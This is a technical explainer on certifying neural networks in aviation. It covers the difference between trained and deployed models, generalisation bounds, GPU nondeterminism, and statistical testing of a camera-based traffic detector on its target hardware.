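# Verifying neural networks on the deployed model: evidence for certifying safety-critical systems

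## What is the difference between a trained model and an inference model?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. Engineers train the network by running it on many examples, measuring its errors and changing the weights in small steps until the errors are acceptably low. The result is the trained model. For a product such as an aircraft, they then convert the trained model into a form that another computer, usually a smaller one, can run. This converted version is the inference model, or deployed model. "Inference" means computing a network's output for a given input.

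The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) makes the same distinction in its 2024 concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, where the inference model is the trained model after it has been transformed to suit the computer it will run on. Crews and passengers depend only on the inference model, but developers collect much of their evidence on the trained model, and the conversion can change the network's behaviour. An aviation authority therefore needs to know which model a piece of evidence describes.

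### A traffic detector

A camera system for detecting other aircraft, developed by the Swiss company Daedalean, shows how the two versions come about. It is the worked example in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a report first issued in 2021 that came out of a joint project between EASA and Daedalean.

Many aircraft already carry a traffic collision avoidance system, but it detects only aircraft with compatible equipment. The camera system can also find aircraft without that equipment. A camera on the nose produces 12-megapixel images. Conventional software masks out any part of the aircraft's own structure, normalises the colours and cuts each full image into 54 tiles of 512 by 512 pixels. For each tile, the neural network outputs boxes around suspected aircraft, each with a category (fixed-wing, rotorcraft or drone) and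 a confidence between 0 and 1. Conventional software then joins the boxes from successive images into tracks and adds information such as the time to collision. Machine-learned trackers exist, but Cima and colleagues use conventional software for this last stage because it makes the safety analysis easier.

They consider using the system either to advise a pilot, who remains responsible for looking out of the window, or to provide input to the flight computer of a fully autonomous aircraft. Both uses have the same limits: daytime flight in good visibility, from an hour after sunrise to an hour before sunset, at least 300 feet above the ground, with the nose no more than 30 degrees up or down and the wings banked no more than 60 degrees. Limits of this kind, refined for the network itself, make up its operational design domain (ODD), the specified conditions under which it must work as intended.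 The refined list can include image properties, such as brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. It also covers how often each value occurs and which values occur together.

### Certification and assurance levels

Certification is an authority's formal finding that a design meets the applicable safety rules. EASA makes that finding in the European Union, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes it in the United States. The company seeking approval, called the applicant, has to supply the evidence. The applicant earns certification credit for each piece of evidence that the authority accepts as counting towards a requirement.

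The amount of evidence the applicant needs depends on what happens if the system fails. The main reference for software is DO-178C, which RTCA publishes in the United States and EUROCAE issues in Europe as ED-12C. *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* explains that each of five failure categories has its own design assurance level, from A for the most severe to E for failures with no effect on safety. The table below combines the usual description of each level, based on Wind River's *What Is DO-178C?*, with the failure severities that Cima and colleagues assign to the traffic detector.

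| Level | Failure condition | Effect | Example from the traffic detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Deaths and loss of the aircraft | On an autonomous aircraft, the detector fails without any indication while other traffic poses a threat |
| B | Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries, or a crew less able to operate the aircraft | On a piloted aircraft, the detector fails without warning the crew while other traffic poses a threat |
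| C | Major | A significantly smaller safety margin or higher crew workload | On a piloted aircraft, the detector fails without warning the crew, with no threat nearby |
| D | Minor | A slightly smaller safety margin or higher crew workload | On a piloted aircraft, the detector fails and warns the crew |
| E | No effect | None on safety | None listed |

The severity of a fault thus depends on the circumstances. A silent failure is Hazardous when a pilot is also looking out and Catastrophic when nobody is. The developer's workload rises with severity. Wind River counts 62 objectives at level C, 69 at level B and 71 at level A. The number of objectives requiring independence, meaning that someone other than the author must do the checking, rises more, from 5 at level C to 30 at level A. EASA's current guidance for neural networks excludes levels A and B.

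### From requirement to code

Under DO-178C, developers start with the requirements that the aircraft system places on the software and refine them until they are precise enough to program from. They then write source code to meet the detailed requirements, and a compiler turns it into the executable program that runs in the aircraft. At each step they record how the new items correspond to those from the step before, so a reviewer can trace any requirement to the lines that implement it and any line back to the reason it is there. The developers also derive tests from the requirements, then measure structural coverage, the share of the code that those tests ran. Code that no test reached points to a missing test, a missing requirement or code with no purpose. The lower assurance levels leave out some of these steps.

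The traffic detector has conventional parts for which all this works well. For instance, the system must suppress its output below 300 feet, because vehicles and parked aircraft could otherwise set off false alerts during take-off and landing. Cima and colleagues rate a loss of this function as Major. A developer can write the rule as one sentence, implement it as one comparison, and test it at 299, 300 and 301 feet. Anyone can check that all three agree.

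The network is also required to find the aircraft in the image, but no programmer writes down what an aircraft looks like from every angle, at every distance and against every background. That information comes from training images in which people or tools have marked the aircraft. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, work through the consequences for the conventional chain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*.

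Developers therefore cannot trace requirements to individual weights. The code that runs a network is mostly loops that multiply and add, and much the same loops could run a network that reads handwritten digits. The values of the weights make the program an aircraft detector, but no single weight corresponds to a requirement. Structural coverage also stops being useful, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree. A developer can reach 100% coverage with a single test image and still know almost nothing about which aircraft the network misses.

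Unwanted behaviour can enter in the same way. Cima and colleagues mention a network that consistently detected traffic cones as helicopters. Such an error is systematic, but it can arise without any faulty code, so a code review would not find it. Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that a trained network's outputs are neither random nor unpredictable, and that similar inputs give consistent responses, which follow correlations in the data rather than rules an engineer wrote.

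For this reason EASA adds learning assurance to the conventional methods, meaning planned activities that give confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in data, training and implementation. Learning assurance does not replace DO-178C. Once training is over and the weights no longer change, the network is a fixed calculation that a programmer can implement from a specification like any other. The conventional methods do not cover the step from the requirement to the weights, but they do apply from the weights to the executable program, provided that somebody has described the network exactly.

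### From graphics processors to the aircraft

The training environment is the hardware and software that developers use to train the network and first evaluate it. For a network like the traffic detector, this is usually a cluster of machines with graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many simple calculations in parallel, running a general-purpose framework such as PyTorch or TensorFlow. For each batch of images, the computer makes a forward pass, which computes the network's output, and compares the result with the correct answer. It then makes a backward pass, which computes how a change in each weight would alter the error, and adjusts the weights. Training may take millions of these steps. The environment has to be fast, and flexible enough for developers to try different network designs and settings, but it does not have to produce outputs within a deadline.

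The target platform is the hardware and software on which the inference model runs in service. It runs only the forward pass, but in an aircraft it must finish that pass on time for every frame. Cima and colleagues roughly estimate that an object detector handling six 12-megapixel images a second can have about 100 million parameters and need about ten trillion operations per second. Ordinary processors with aviation certification evidence lacked that power when they wrote. GPUs have it, but their makers keep much of the internal design secret, which makes certification evidence hard to produce. Chips with custom logic offer more insight and control, but require designing and verifying that logic. Whichever hardware an applicant chooses, it will probably differ from the machine that trained the model.

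| | Training environment | Target platform |
|---|---|---|
| Model it runs | Trained model | Inference model |
| Calculation | Forward and backward passes | Forward pass only |
| Data | Large volumes | Small volumes, as they arrive |
| Timing | No deadline | Real time |
| Typical hardware | Commercial GPU clusters, sometimes rented in the cloud | Custom hardware suited to flight |
| Role in flight | None | Safety-critical |

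To turn a trained model into an inference model, developers first remove the parts used only for training, such as the backward pass. They then export the network to a format that does not depend on the training framework, and a compiler or a programmer produces code for the target platform. Developers may also simplify the network to save time and memory, for example by representing numbers less precisely. All these changes, including the change of file format, count as model transformations.

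The trained model and the inference model can give different outputs even when they implement the same network. Mathematically, a network is a precisely defined function, a graph of operations with fixed weights. But developers always measure an implementation of that function, so Cima and colleagues treat the trained model as tied to its training environment. Two software libraries may implement the same operation but handle the edges of an image differently, or add the same numbers in a different order and round differently. Suppose that the system reports an aircraft whenever the confidence exceeds 0.5. If such a difference lowers the confidence for a distant helicopter from 0.501 to 0.499, the inference model misses a helicopter that the trained model detects.

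Let f be the true function, which gives the correct boxes for any image x. The trained model, f̂, approximates f. If T is all the transformations together, the inference model is T f̂. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) calls the inference model the "target model" and counts the platform and its configuration as part of it. The paper places the ML model description between the trained model and the inference model, as an unambiguous specification of the trained network from which engineers can build the inference model. The description contains the operations, the weights and how they fit together, but not training details such as the learning rate.

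### Three data sets

Developers divide their data into three sets. The training data set determines the weights. The validation data set helps them choose between candidates, such as networks with different numbers of layers, and they may use it many times. They hold back the test data set until they have chosen a model, then use it to measure its performance. Under the EASA guidance, developers use the test set on both the trained model and the inference model, and they need to explain any difference between the two results.

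The test set is useful only if it has not influenced the design. If developers look at the test result, change the network and test again on the same images, they begin to fit the network to the test set. This may make the set invalid and force them to collect a new one. For safety-related uses, the test set must also share no data points with the other two sets. That rule alone does not guarantee independence for a camera system, because successive images from one flight are nearly identical. A developer who assigned frames to the sets at random would test the network on near-copies of its training images. Keeping all the images from each flight in the same set avoids this problem.

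### Performance, generalisation, stability and robustness

An applicant has to show several properties of a network, and for the traffic detector each of them has a concrete meaning.

Performance is how closely the outputs match the correct answers, by a chosen measure on a stated set of data. One such measure is the share of aircraft in the test images that the detector finds. The answer must also arrive in time, which is a separate requirement that only the target platform can meet.

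Generalisation is the ability to perform well on new data from the same distribution as the training data. The detector will be used on images of aircraft over towns, lakes and cloud formations that appear in none of its training images. It generalises if it detects these aircraft about as reliably as it detected those in the training images.

Stability means that small expected changes in the input do not change the output unacceptably. In EASA's formulation, whenever two inputs x and x′ differ by less than a small amount δ, the outputs differ by less than a small amount ε:

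‖x′ − x‖ < δ ⇒ ‖f̂(x′) − f̂(x)‖ < ε

Noise in the camera sensor slightly alters the pixels from one image to the next. In a stable detector the box around an aircraft then stays almost where it was, and the aircraft does not turn into a drone. (Stability of the learning algorithm is another matter. It concerns whether small changes in the training data would have produced a very different network.)

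Robustness means that behaviour stays acceptable in adverse conditions. These include edge cases, in which one operating condition has a rare value, and corner cases, in which at least two do. For example, a low sun shortly before the permitted flying time ends is an edge case, and the same sun during a 60-degree bank is a corner case. Adverse conditions also include inputs from outside the ODD and inputs designed to mislead the network. EASA's glossary also uses "robustness" in a wider sense that includes generalisation, but EASA's tests for adverse conditions are separate from those for generalisation.

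Generalisation is the hardest of these to measure directly, because it concerns images that do not exist yet. The usual approach compares two errors. The generalisation gap is

G(f̂, D_train) = |E_out(f̂, m) − E_in(f̂, D_train, m)|

where f̂ is the model and D_train is the training data set. The error metric m gives a number for how far an output lies from the correct answer, with 0 for a perfect match. E_in, the in-sample error, is the average of m over the training data:

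E_in(f̂, D_train, m) = (1/|D_train|) Σ m(f̂(x), f(x))

The sum runs over every image x in the training set, and |D_train| is the number of images. E_out, the out-of-sample error, is the average of the same metric over all inputs the model may receive in operation, weighted by how likely each input is. The vertical bars around the difference mean that only its size counts.

Suppose m is 1 when the detector gets an image wrong and 0 when it gets it right. If the detector is wrong on 2% of the training images and would be wrong on 5% of images in service, the gap is 3 percentage points. The applicant needs a low in-sample error as well as a small gap, because a detector that fails on 40% of the training images and 41% of the images in service has a gap of only one percentage point but is too unreliable to use in flight.

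Developers can compute E_in but not E_out, since that would take every image the aircraft will ever record. They can instead offer a generalisation bound, a statement that with a given probability the gap, or the operational error itself, stays below a given value. The bound assumes that the inputs in service follow the distribution from which the developers drew their data. It also concerns an average, and Cima and colleagues warn that an average over the whole operating space can hide weak performance in some part of it. Rare conditions contribute little to E_out, so a detector could have an excellent bound and still fail regularly against a low sun, which is a good reason to test robustness separately.

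The formula holds for one particular model, which is easy to overlook. The result describes the trained model in the training environment if the formula is applied to f̂, and the inference model if it is applied to T f̂. The two in-sample errors may be almost equal, but they are measured separately.

### The W-shaped process

Conventional aviation development follows a V, in which engineers work down from requirements to implementation and then back up through tests at each level. EASA and Daedalean extended the V to a W in their first joint report, in 2020, and the draft aviation standard for machine learning has adopted a similar shape. In the first V, developers design and verify the trained model. They start from the network's requirements, collect and prepare the data, choose the network designs and metrics, train, and evaluate the chosen model on the test set. In the second V, they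 implement and verify the inference model. They convert the network for the target platform and check the converted version there for accuracy, execution time and memory use. They then confirm that they used the data correctly throughout and that the finished component meets the original requirements. The ML model description, at the middle peak of the W, is the result of the first V and the specification for the second. At the end of the second V, an applicant can either measure a property such as accuracy again on the inference model or rely on the result for the trained model. In the latter case, Cima and colleagues consider it fundamental to understand how the conversion affected the network.

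## Why can some properties not be shown in the training environment?

Four obstacles prevent an applicant from measuring every property once, on the trained model in its fast training environment, which would save a great deal of work. Error bounds computed from the training data are too loose to be useful, and the software and hardware used for training are very hard to qualify. These two obstacles are practical, and more data, better theorems or more engineering could reduce them. The other two are matters of principle. The program measured in the training environment is not the one that runs on the aircraft, and properties such as execution time do not exist until there is a target platform.

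### Bounds from training data are too loose

If developers could bound the generalisation gap from the training data alone, they would need no further images to show that the network generalises. EASA asks applicants for bounds of this form:

P(G(f̂, D_train) < ε) > 1 − δ

Here ε is the largest gap the applicant will accept, and δ is the probability that the statement fails because the developers happened to draw an unusual training set.

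EASA's worked formula goes back to the mathematicians Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. For N training examples it gives

G < √((d · log(2N/d) + log(1/δ)) / N)

where d is the VC dimension of the model family, meaning all the networks that share one design and differ only in their weights. Suppose the networks answer yes or no. The VC dimension is the largest number of images for which the family can produce every possible combination of answers. A family with a large d can fit even random labels, so a low training error is weak evidence about new images.

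With d = 1 million and N = 10 million, 2N/d is 20, its natural logarithm is about 3, and the numerator is about 3 million. Even δ = 0.000001 adds only 14 to this. Dividing by 10 million gives 0.30, and the square root is 0.55. A detector that is wrong on 2% of its training images would therefore have a guaranteed error of at most 57% in service. Reducing the gap to 0.01 takes about 124 billion examples, which would take about 650 years to collect with a camera recording six images a second. Counting each of the 54 tiles in an image separately cuts this to 12 years, but the formula requires independent examples, and neighbouring tiles and successive frames are alike.

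A VC dimension of 1 million is also modest. Cima and colleagues quote a result for networks that use the common ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero. In such a network with L layers and W weights, the VC dimension d grows at most in proportion to W · L · log W. For a detector with 100 million weights, the applicant would have to assume a d well above 100 million and would need proportionally more data.

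The formula is so loose because it covers every set of weights the design allows, including weights that memorise the training images and fail on everything else. It depends on the design and the amount of data, not on how training found the weights. EASA concludes that for large models such as neural networks, these bounds are often too large without an unreasonable amount of training data, though it does not rule out tighter bounds in the foreseeable future.

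### What newer bounds achieve

Much of the recent progress comes from PAC-Bayes bounds. Before training, the developer assigns a probability, the prior, to every network that training might produce. As *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) explains, the penalty in the bound then depends on the prior probability of the chosen network, and any procedure may do the choosing. A common prior favours networks with short descriptions, so a developer who can compress the network gets a better bound. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, give the basic form:

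R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Δ · √((L(h) · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

R(h) is the expected error in operation, R̂(h) is the training error, and Δ is the largest possible loss, which is 1 if answers are scored only as right or wrong. L(h) is the length of the network's description in bits, and n is the number of independent training examples.

For a network with 1 million weights and 10 million training images, storing each weight in 32 bits gives a penalty of 1.05. No error rate can exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous (it gives no information). Compressing each weight to 4 bits lowers the penalty to 0.37, and compressing it to 1 bit lowers the penalty to 0.19. Even then, the guarantee is only that the error rate is at most 19 percentage points higher than in training, which is far too weak for a traffic detector.

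Qiu and colleagues describe large language models indirectly, using about 1 bit per parameter. A "student" network generates candidate training texts, and a stronger "teacher" network selects which ones the student is trained on. The student can be rebuilt exactly from its starting state and the list of selections, which takes few bits wherever the two networks already agree. The resulting bounds for billion-parameter models are the best so far, and they tighten as models and training data grow together. However, they hold only for the student, not for the teacher, which is the network a developer would normally have trained and wanted to certify.

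*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (Than and Phan, 2025) aims to avoid that substitution. Its method divides the space of possible images into 200 regions, counts the training images in each, and computes a bound from the counts and the training error. Than and Phan applied it to 30 published image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million labelled photographs. The table gives two of their results, each with a stated confidence of at least 95%.

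| Network | Training error | Test error | Certified error, random regions | Certified error, regions fitted to held-out images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (V1) | 13.1% | 23.9% | 49.8% | 39.6% |
| ConvNeXt Large | 3.8% | 15.6% | 40.5% | 30.3% |

In both rows the certified error is the training error plus a constant, 36.7 points for random regions and 26.5 for fitted ones. The constant depends on the images and the regions but not on the network. A lookup table that stores every training image with its label and answers wrongly on all other images would have zero training error and close to 100% error in operation, yet with fitted regions the formula gives it a certified error of 26.5%. Than and Phan's theorem allows the model to depend on the training data and requires only independent examples and a bounded loss, so it covers the table. The theorem therefore cannot hold as generally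 as stated, and an authority should not accept the certificates without a further condition that rules such cases out. Even if the certificates were valid, a guarantee that a network errs on no more than 30% of images would be of little use for finding other aircraft.

Some older measures can also mislead a developer into choosing the worse of two networks. Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues reviewed the available methods in *MLEAP*, a 2024 research report for EASA, and warned that some measures based on the size of the weights correlate negatively with generalisation.

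Training data alone do not yet give a usable guarantee for large networks. A better theorem could in principle provide one, and a separate test set already gives tighter bounds.

### The training software and hardware are hard to qualify

Each of these formulas requires a training error, which a computer has to measure. Cima and colleagues describe four layers of software between the developer and the GPU. A kernel here is a small program that runs on the GPU.

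| Layer | Task | Examples | Source code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Holds the network's graph and organises training | PyTorch, TensorFlow | Open |
| Kernel library | Supplies fast versions of standard operations | cuDNN, MIOpen, oneDNN | cuDNN closed, the others open |
| Job execution | Runs the kernels on blocks of data | CUDA, ROCm | CUDA closed, ROCm open |
| Device control | Moves data and controls the GPU | NVIDIA and AMD drivers | NVIDIA closed, AMD partly open |

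Open code can be too large for anyone to review in full. In April 2021, TensorFlow had more than 9,500 C++ source files and 3,000 Python files. Outsiders also cannot inspect everything beneath the closed layers. For example, NVIDIA documents an instruction set called PTX, but proprietary software translates it into the instructions the chip executes. One AMD chip needs about 650 kilobytes of microcode, low-level software that controls power management and scheduling, and AMD treats it as a trade secret. When Daedalean looked into using GPUs on board aircraft, it signed the vendors' confidentiality agreements but still learned too little for more than a very basic safety analysis. Developers who rent cloud machines also have to trust the provider to execute the right instructions.

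Closed code can contain faults that its users do not know about. In *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied cuBLAS, NVIDIA's closed library for matrix multiplication, from the outside until they could reproduce its results bit for bit on three GPU models. They also found a logic bug in the library.

DO-178C requires tool qualification when a tool replaces, reduces or automates a required step and nobody checks its output in the prescribed way. The strictest criterion applies to tools that could insert an error into the airborne software, and less strict ones apply to tools that could only fail to detect an error. Cima and colleagues suggest that the training environment could fall under the strictest criterion, because the weights it produces end up in the aircraft. They think the requirements might be impossible to meet.

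Under the rule, developers may not need to qualify the tools that produced the weights if they verify the weights thoroughly after training. A network that passes every necessary test is acceptable even if a driver fault disturbed its training. But if developers run those tests on the same GPUs with the same libraries, a fault that distorts the network's outputs may also distort the test results. The difficulty of qualification therefore matters most when the applicant wants credit for measurements made in the training environment.

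### The same calculation can give different results

Computers store most of the numbers in a network with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1, but 100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) gives 0, because the computer rounds the sum in brackets to −100,000,000. A GPU divides long sums among thousands of parallel threads and then combines the partial sums.

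The order in which partial results are combined can vary for several reasons, and *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites two that are listed in framework documentation. Atomic operations add partial results in whatever order the threads finish. Automatic tuning tries several algorithms for an operation and keeps the fastest, which may differ between runs.

A single GPU usually repeats its own results, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), but different GPU models may produce different results. The vendor's libraries choose kernels according to the chip and the shape of the data. They also often perform nominally 32-bit multiplications in TF32, a format that keeps only 10 bits of each number's significant digits, unless the developer disables it. *Hawkeye* (2026) adds that the way tensor cores, the matrix-multiplication units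 in modern GPUs, accumulate sums depends on the implementation.

Frameworks offer deterministic settings, but *EigenAI* (2026) notes that these cover only some operations. Yang and colleagues report that PyTorch guarantees its deterministic mode for one release on one platform. They add that a driver update can change the results of an unchanged program, because the driver sometimes generates the final machine code when the program loads.

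Yang and colleagues cite measurements on a language model with 7 billion parameters, in which changing the batch size, the number of GPUs or the GPU generation shifted accuracy by up to nine percentage points. That figure probably overstates the risk for a traffic detector. A language model uses each word it produces to calculate the next, so an early difference can change all the later words, whereas the detector makes a single pass over each tile.

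Training is more like the language model in this respect, because each step starts from the weights left by the previous one. *Reproducible by Seed?* cites work by Summers and Dinneen, who found that changing a single bit in the initial weights leads to a vastly different final network. This does not by itself make the deployed network unsafe, because only one final network goes into the aircraft. But when developers correct some mislabelled images and train again, they cannot easily tell which changes in behaviour come from the correction and which from chance. EASA asks for evidence that the training process is reproducible, but it links this to low variance between trained models and does not require them to be bit-for-bit identical.

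### The measured network is not the one in service

Even with a perfectly repeatable, fully qualified training environment, an applicant's measurements would describe the trained model f̂, not the deployed model T f̂ that runs on the aircraft.

Two deployments can behave differently even if their weight files are identical. Eamaz and Soltanalian (2026), in *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models*, note that a language model's outputs also depend on how precisely the computer stores intermediate results, how it scales them and where it cuts off extreme values. A bound based only on the weights is the same whether intermediate results are stored in 16 bits or 4. They therefore derive bounds for the complete implementation, which they define as the weights together with all these rules. These bounds are non-vacuous, but an applicant can compute them only after deciding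 how the deployed version will do its arithmetic.

Compression bounds raise the same difficulty. The developer compresses the network to get a short description of it, and the guarantee then covers the compressed network. Than and Phan object that nothing generally limits how much this network differs from the original. The objection does not apply if the developer deploys the compressed network, but then the guarantee is for the inference model.

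Extra measurements of f̂ cannot remove this obstacle, even in principle, because they do not measure T f̂. An applicant needs a separate argument that the two models behave alike, and how hard this is to show depends on the conversion. Removing the backward pass is easy to justify, but pruning, which removes weights and usually involves further training, is much harder.

### Some properties exist only on the target

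The training environment has no deadline, so a result obtained there cannot show that the detector meets one. At six images a second and 54 tiles per image, a target platform that processes tiles one after another has about 3 milliseconds for each. The system needs an answer even in the slowest case, so the detector's worst-case execution time matters, not just its average speed. The worst case depends on the target's processor, its memory and whatever else is running at the same time.

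Even testing on the same model of chip may not be enough. Cima and colleagues explain that GPU makers sell chips with faulty regions switched off, so two chips sold as the same product can differ in timing and in how they route data. Many chips also change speed with temperature and supply voltage. A test in an air-conditioned computer room is therefore poor evidence of how a chip will behave in an aircraft.

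EASA lists latency, worst-case execution time, memory and processing power among the requirements on the implementation. Developers can estimate some of these early, for instance memory by adding up the size of the weights, but they have to confirm them on the target hardware.

The input can also differ. During training, the traffic detector receives stored images already processed by one version of the masking, colour-normalisation and tiling software. In flight, it receives images from the installed camera, processed by the aircraft's own version of that software. If the aircraft's software normalises colours slightly differently, the network receives images unlike those it was trained on, and a test on stored tiles will not reveal the difference. EASA names the use of different cameras in design and operation as a possible source of bias in the data. It expects tests of the machine-learning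 component on the target platform, and again with representative connections to the rest of the system, including the sensors that feed it directly.

Developers can play recorded flights through the real camera interface or simulate the target's processor in software. Both methods find problems early, but their value as evidence depends on how well the recording or simulator matches the real equipment, and developers still need the target to show that match.

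### What the training environment can still contribute

Results from the training environment still have value. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes the draft aviation standard as it then stood, which assigned generalisation, stability and robustness to the verification of the trained model. The inference model then had to preserve the trained model's properties, and its performance, robustness and compatibility had to be demonstrated on the target hardware. EASA also lets applicants seek credit from the training environment if they qualify that environment accordingly.

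Loose bounds may not be a problem for small networks. Cofer describes networks with a few numerical inputs, each with a known range, for which developers can test the whole operating domain at high resolution. For some of these, they can also round every input to a value in the training data, so the network never receives a new one. Neither method works for camera images, which have far too many possible values.

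Qualifying a complete GPU stack would require cooperation that vendors have so far refused, but an applicant could instead qualify a much smaller program that computes only the forward pass and is simple enough to review. It could run, with no deadline to meet, on an ordinary processor that already has certification evidence. The object detector that Cima and colleagues describe needs roughly 1.7 trillion operations per image. A processor that manages 100 billion operations a second would take 17 seconds per image and less than three weeks for 100,000 images. That is slow but feasible, so the qualification problem is one of cost. This approach would provide trustworthy evidence about the network as a mathematical function, but not about the converted version on the aircraft.

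Reproducible training would instead support the claim that the declared data and code produced these weights. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 1.6 billion parameters so that anyone can repeat any training step and compare the result bit for bit. They distinguish determinism (the same result every time on one machine) from reproducibility (the same result on different kinds of hardware). An auditor can repeat a step on an NVIDIA GPU, an Apple GPU or an ordinary processor.

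To achieve this, the developers used RepOps, a library from their company, Gensyn, that *Verde* (2025) also describes. RepOps performs each sum in the same order on all hardware. It rounds separately after each multiplication and each addition, because some chips combine the two and round only once. It also sets extremely small numbers to zero, as Apple's GPUs already do. A formula generates random numbers from only the starting seed and the position in the sequence, so the number of processors does not affect them. The training texts follow the same order however many machines share the work. Gensyn published the data, the code and copies of the model saved every 100 steps.

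Such control takes effort and can reduce speed. Yang and colleagues cite kernels that multiply matrices about 20% more slowly after being rewritten to keep a fixed order. But they also describe DeepSeek-V4, a large language model whose developers made the whole training process deterministic and report little or no slowdown in most cases. A detector with 100 million parameters is far smaller than DeepSeek-V4, so an aviation company could probably make its training deterministic too.

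Agreement between different kinds of hardware would be strong evidence that no chip or driver fault had altered the weights. It would be weaker evidence against errors in the shared software, because a mistake in RepOps would produce the same wrong result on every machine. It would not show that the training images were representative or that the network works well in flight. Reproducible training could therefore earn certification credit for traceability and the integrity of the training run, but the applicant would still have to establish generalisation, timing and behaviour with the real sensors by other means.

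## How can tests on the deployed model show that it generalises?

An applicant who cannot rely on the training environment can measure the inference model directly. Once development ends, that model is a fixed function from images to outputs. Its error rate in service is a single unknown number, which the applicant can estimate from a random sample, much as a pollster estimates the share of voters who support a party.

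1. Developers freeze the inference model, including the weights, the compiled code and any constants set during conversion.
2. A separate team draws n new images from the conditions in which the aircraft will fly. None of these images has influenced the model.
3. The target platform processes each image, and the team scores the output 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong.
4. Because the team draws the images independently and after the freeze, the scores are independent, and each has an expected value of E_out(T f̂, m), the model's error in operation.
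5. Standard results about averages of independent scores then limit how far the measured average is likely to lie from E_out.

None of these steps depends on how the developers obtained the weights. The substitution argument therefore uses evidence about the finished model in place of evidence about the tools that made it.

Cima and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a different argument. They start from the bounds based on training data, which usually do not depend on the training process either. An applicant can therefore measure the error E_in(T f̂, D, m) on the target platform and use it directly in the formula, without first bounding the trained model's error and then transferring that bound to the deployed model. The applicant no longer has to analyse the conversion as rigorously and needs only some traceability between the two models. They name testing as another source of bounds.

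Cima and colleagues' route requires a bound for the whole family of converted networks, such as all the quantised versions of a design, and nobody may have derived one. A test on fresh data needs no such bound because it concerns only one function. Their route also assumes that the program on the target computes the same function as the abstract network, apart from small rounding errors. Testing relies less on that assumption, since the scores come from the running program, including any faults it has. But the test covers only the conditions under which it is run. A memory fault that appears after ten hours of operation will not show up in a two-hour test, so developers still need conventional software and hardware verification.

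Developers of conventional avionics already run tests on the target computer by default. DO-178C lets them use an emulator or a simulation on another machine for some tests, but they have to justify the difference. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, apply the same principle to a network that the autonomous-flight company Xwing developed to find runways in camera images. They accept that converting the model loses some precision in the weights, because the conversion is deterministic and they compute the final certification metrics on the converted model.

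### Estimating an error rate

Let Ê be the average score on n test images and E the true error rate in operation. The statistician Wassily Hoeffding showed in 1963 that

P(|Ê − E| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²)

To prove this bound, let Z₁ to Zₙ be the scores. For any positive number λ, the average exceeds E by at least ε exactly when exp(λ · Σ(Zᵢ − E)) is at least exp(λnε). By Markov's inequality, the probability that a positive quantity reaches a given level is at most its mean divided by that level. The scores are independent, so the mean of the exponential is a product of n means, one for each image. Each of these is at most exp(λ²/8), because a score lies between 0 and 1. The probability is therefore at most exp(nλ²/8 − λnε), which is smallest at λ = 4ε, where it equals exp(−2nε²). The same bound holds for the probability that the average is too low by at least ε, and adding the two gives the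 factor of 2.

If the applicant accepts a probability δ of a misleading test set, the required number of images is

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

To know the error rate to within 0.01 with 99.9% confidence, the applicant sets ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001. The numerator is then 7.6 and the denominator is 0.0002, so n is about 38,000 images. If the detector is wrong on 5% of these images, the applicant can state that its error rate in operation is between 4% and 6%. At six images a second, the target platform finishes the test in less than two hours.

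The formula does not include the number of weights, so a network with 100 million weights needs no more test images than one with 100 weights. The bound from training data in the previous section required about 124 billion examples for the same margin of 0.01.

### Showing that failures are rare

Hoeffding's inequality is inefficient for very low failure rates, because n grows with the square of 1/ε. A simpler calculation works better if the model passes every test. Suppose its true failure rate is p or more. The probability that it gets n independent images right is then at most (1 − p)ⁿ, which is less than exp(−np). For 95% confidence, the applicant makes this no more than 0.05:

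n = ln(1/0.05) / p ≈ 3/p

The table compares the two methods at 95% confidence for a test with no failures. The last column gives the time one target platform takes to run the smaller of the two tests at six images a second.

| Failure rate to rule out, per image | Images needed, zero-failure bound | Images needed, Hoeffding's inequality | Time on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 15,000 | 50 seconds |
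| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 150 million | 1.4 hours |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 15 billion | 14 hours |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ | 16 years |

A model must be much better than the requirement to have a good chance of passing. With 300,000 images, a model that fails once in 100,000 images passes 5% of the time, and one that fails once in a million passes 74% of the time. An applicant can plan a test that allows one failure, but it then needs about 4.7/p images.

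What counts as one sample also depends on the requirement's unit, which in aviation is usually a flight hour or a whole manoeuvre, such as a landing approach. If the requirement is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, each sample is an hour of flight, and one aircraft would take about 340,000 years to record 3 billion samples.

### Are the test images representative?

Both bounds apply only to the distribution from which the team drew the test images. Suppose the traffic detector misses 20% of aircraft against a low sun and 1% otherwise. If low sun makes up 1% of the test images, the measured error is about 1.2%. If it makes up 5% of the images in service, the true error is about 1.95%. Adding more test images in the same proportions would make the 1.2% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to the true error.

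One remedy is to test each condition separately and weight the results by how often it occurs in flight. This works for a few conditions, but ten conditions with three values each have 59,049 combinations, and no applicant will collect a test set for every one.

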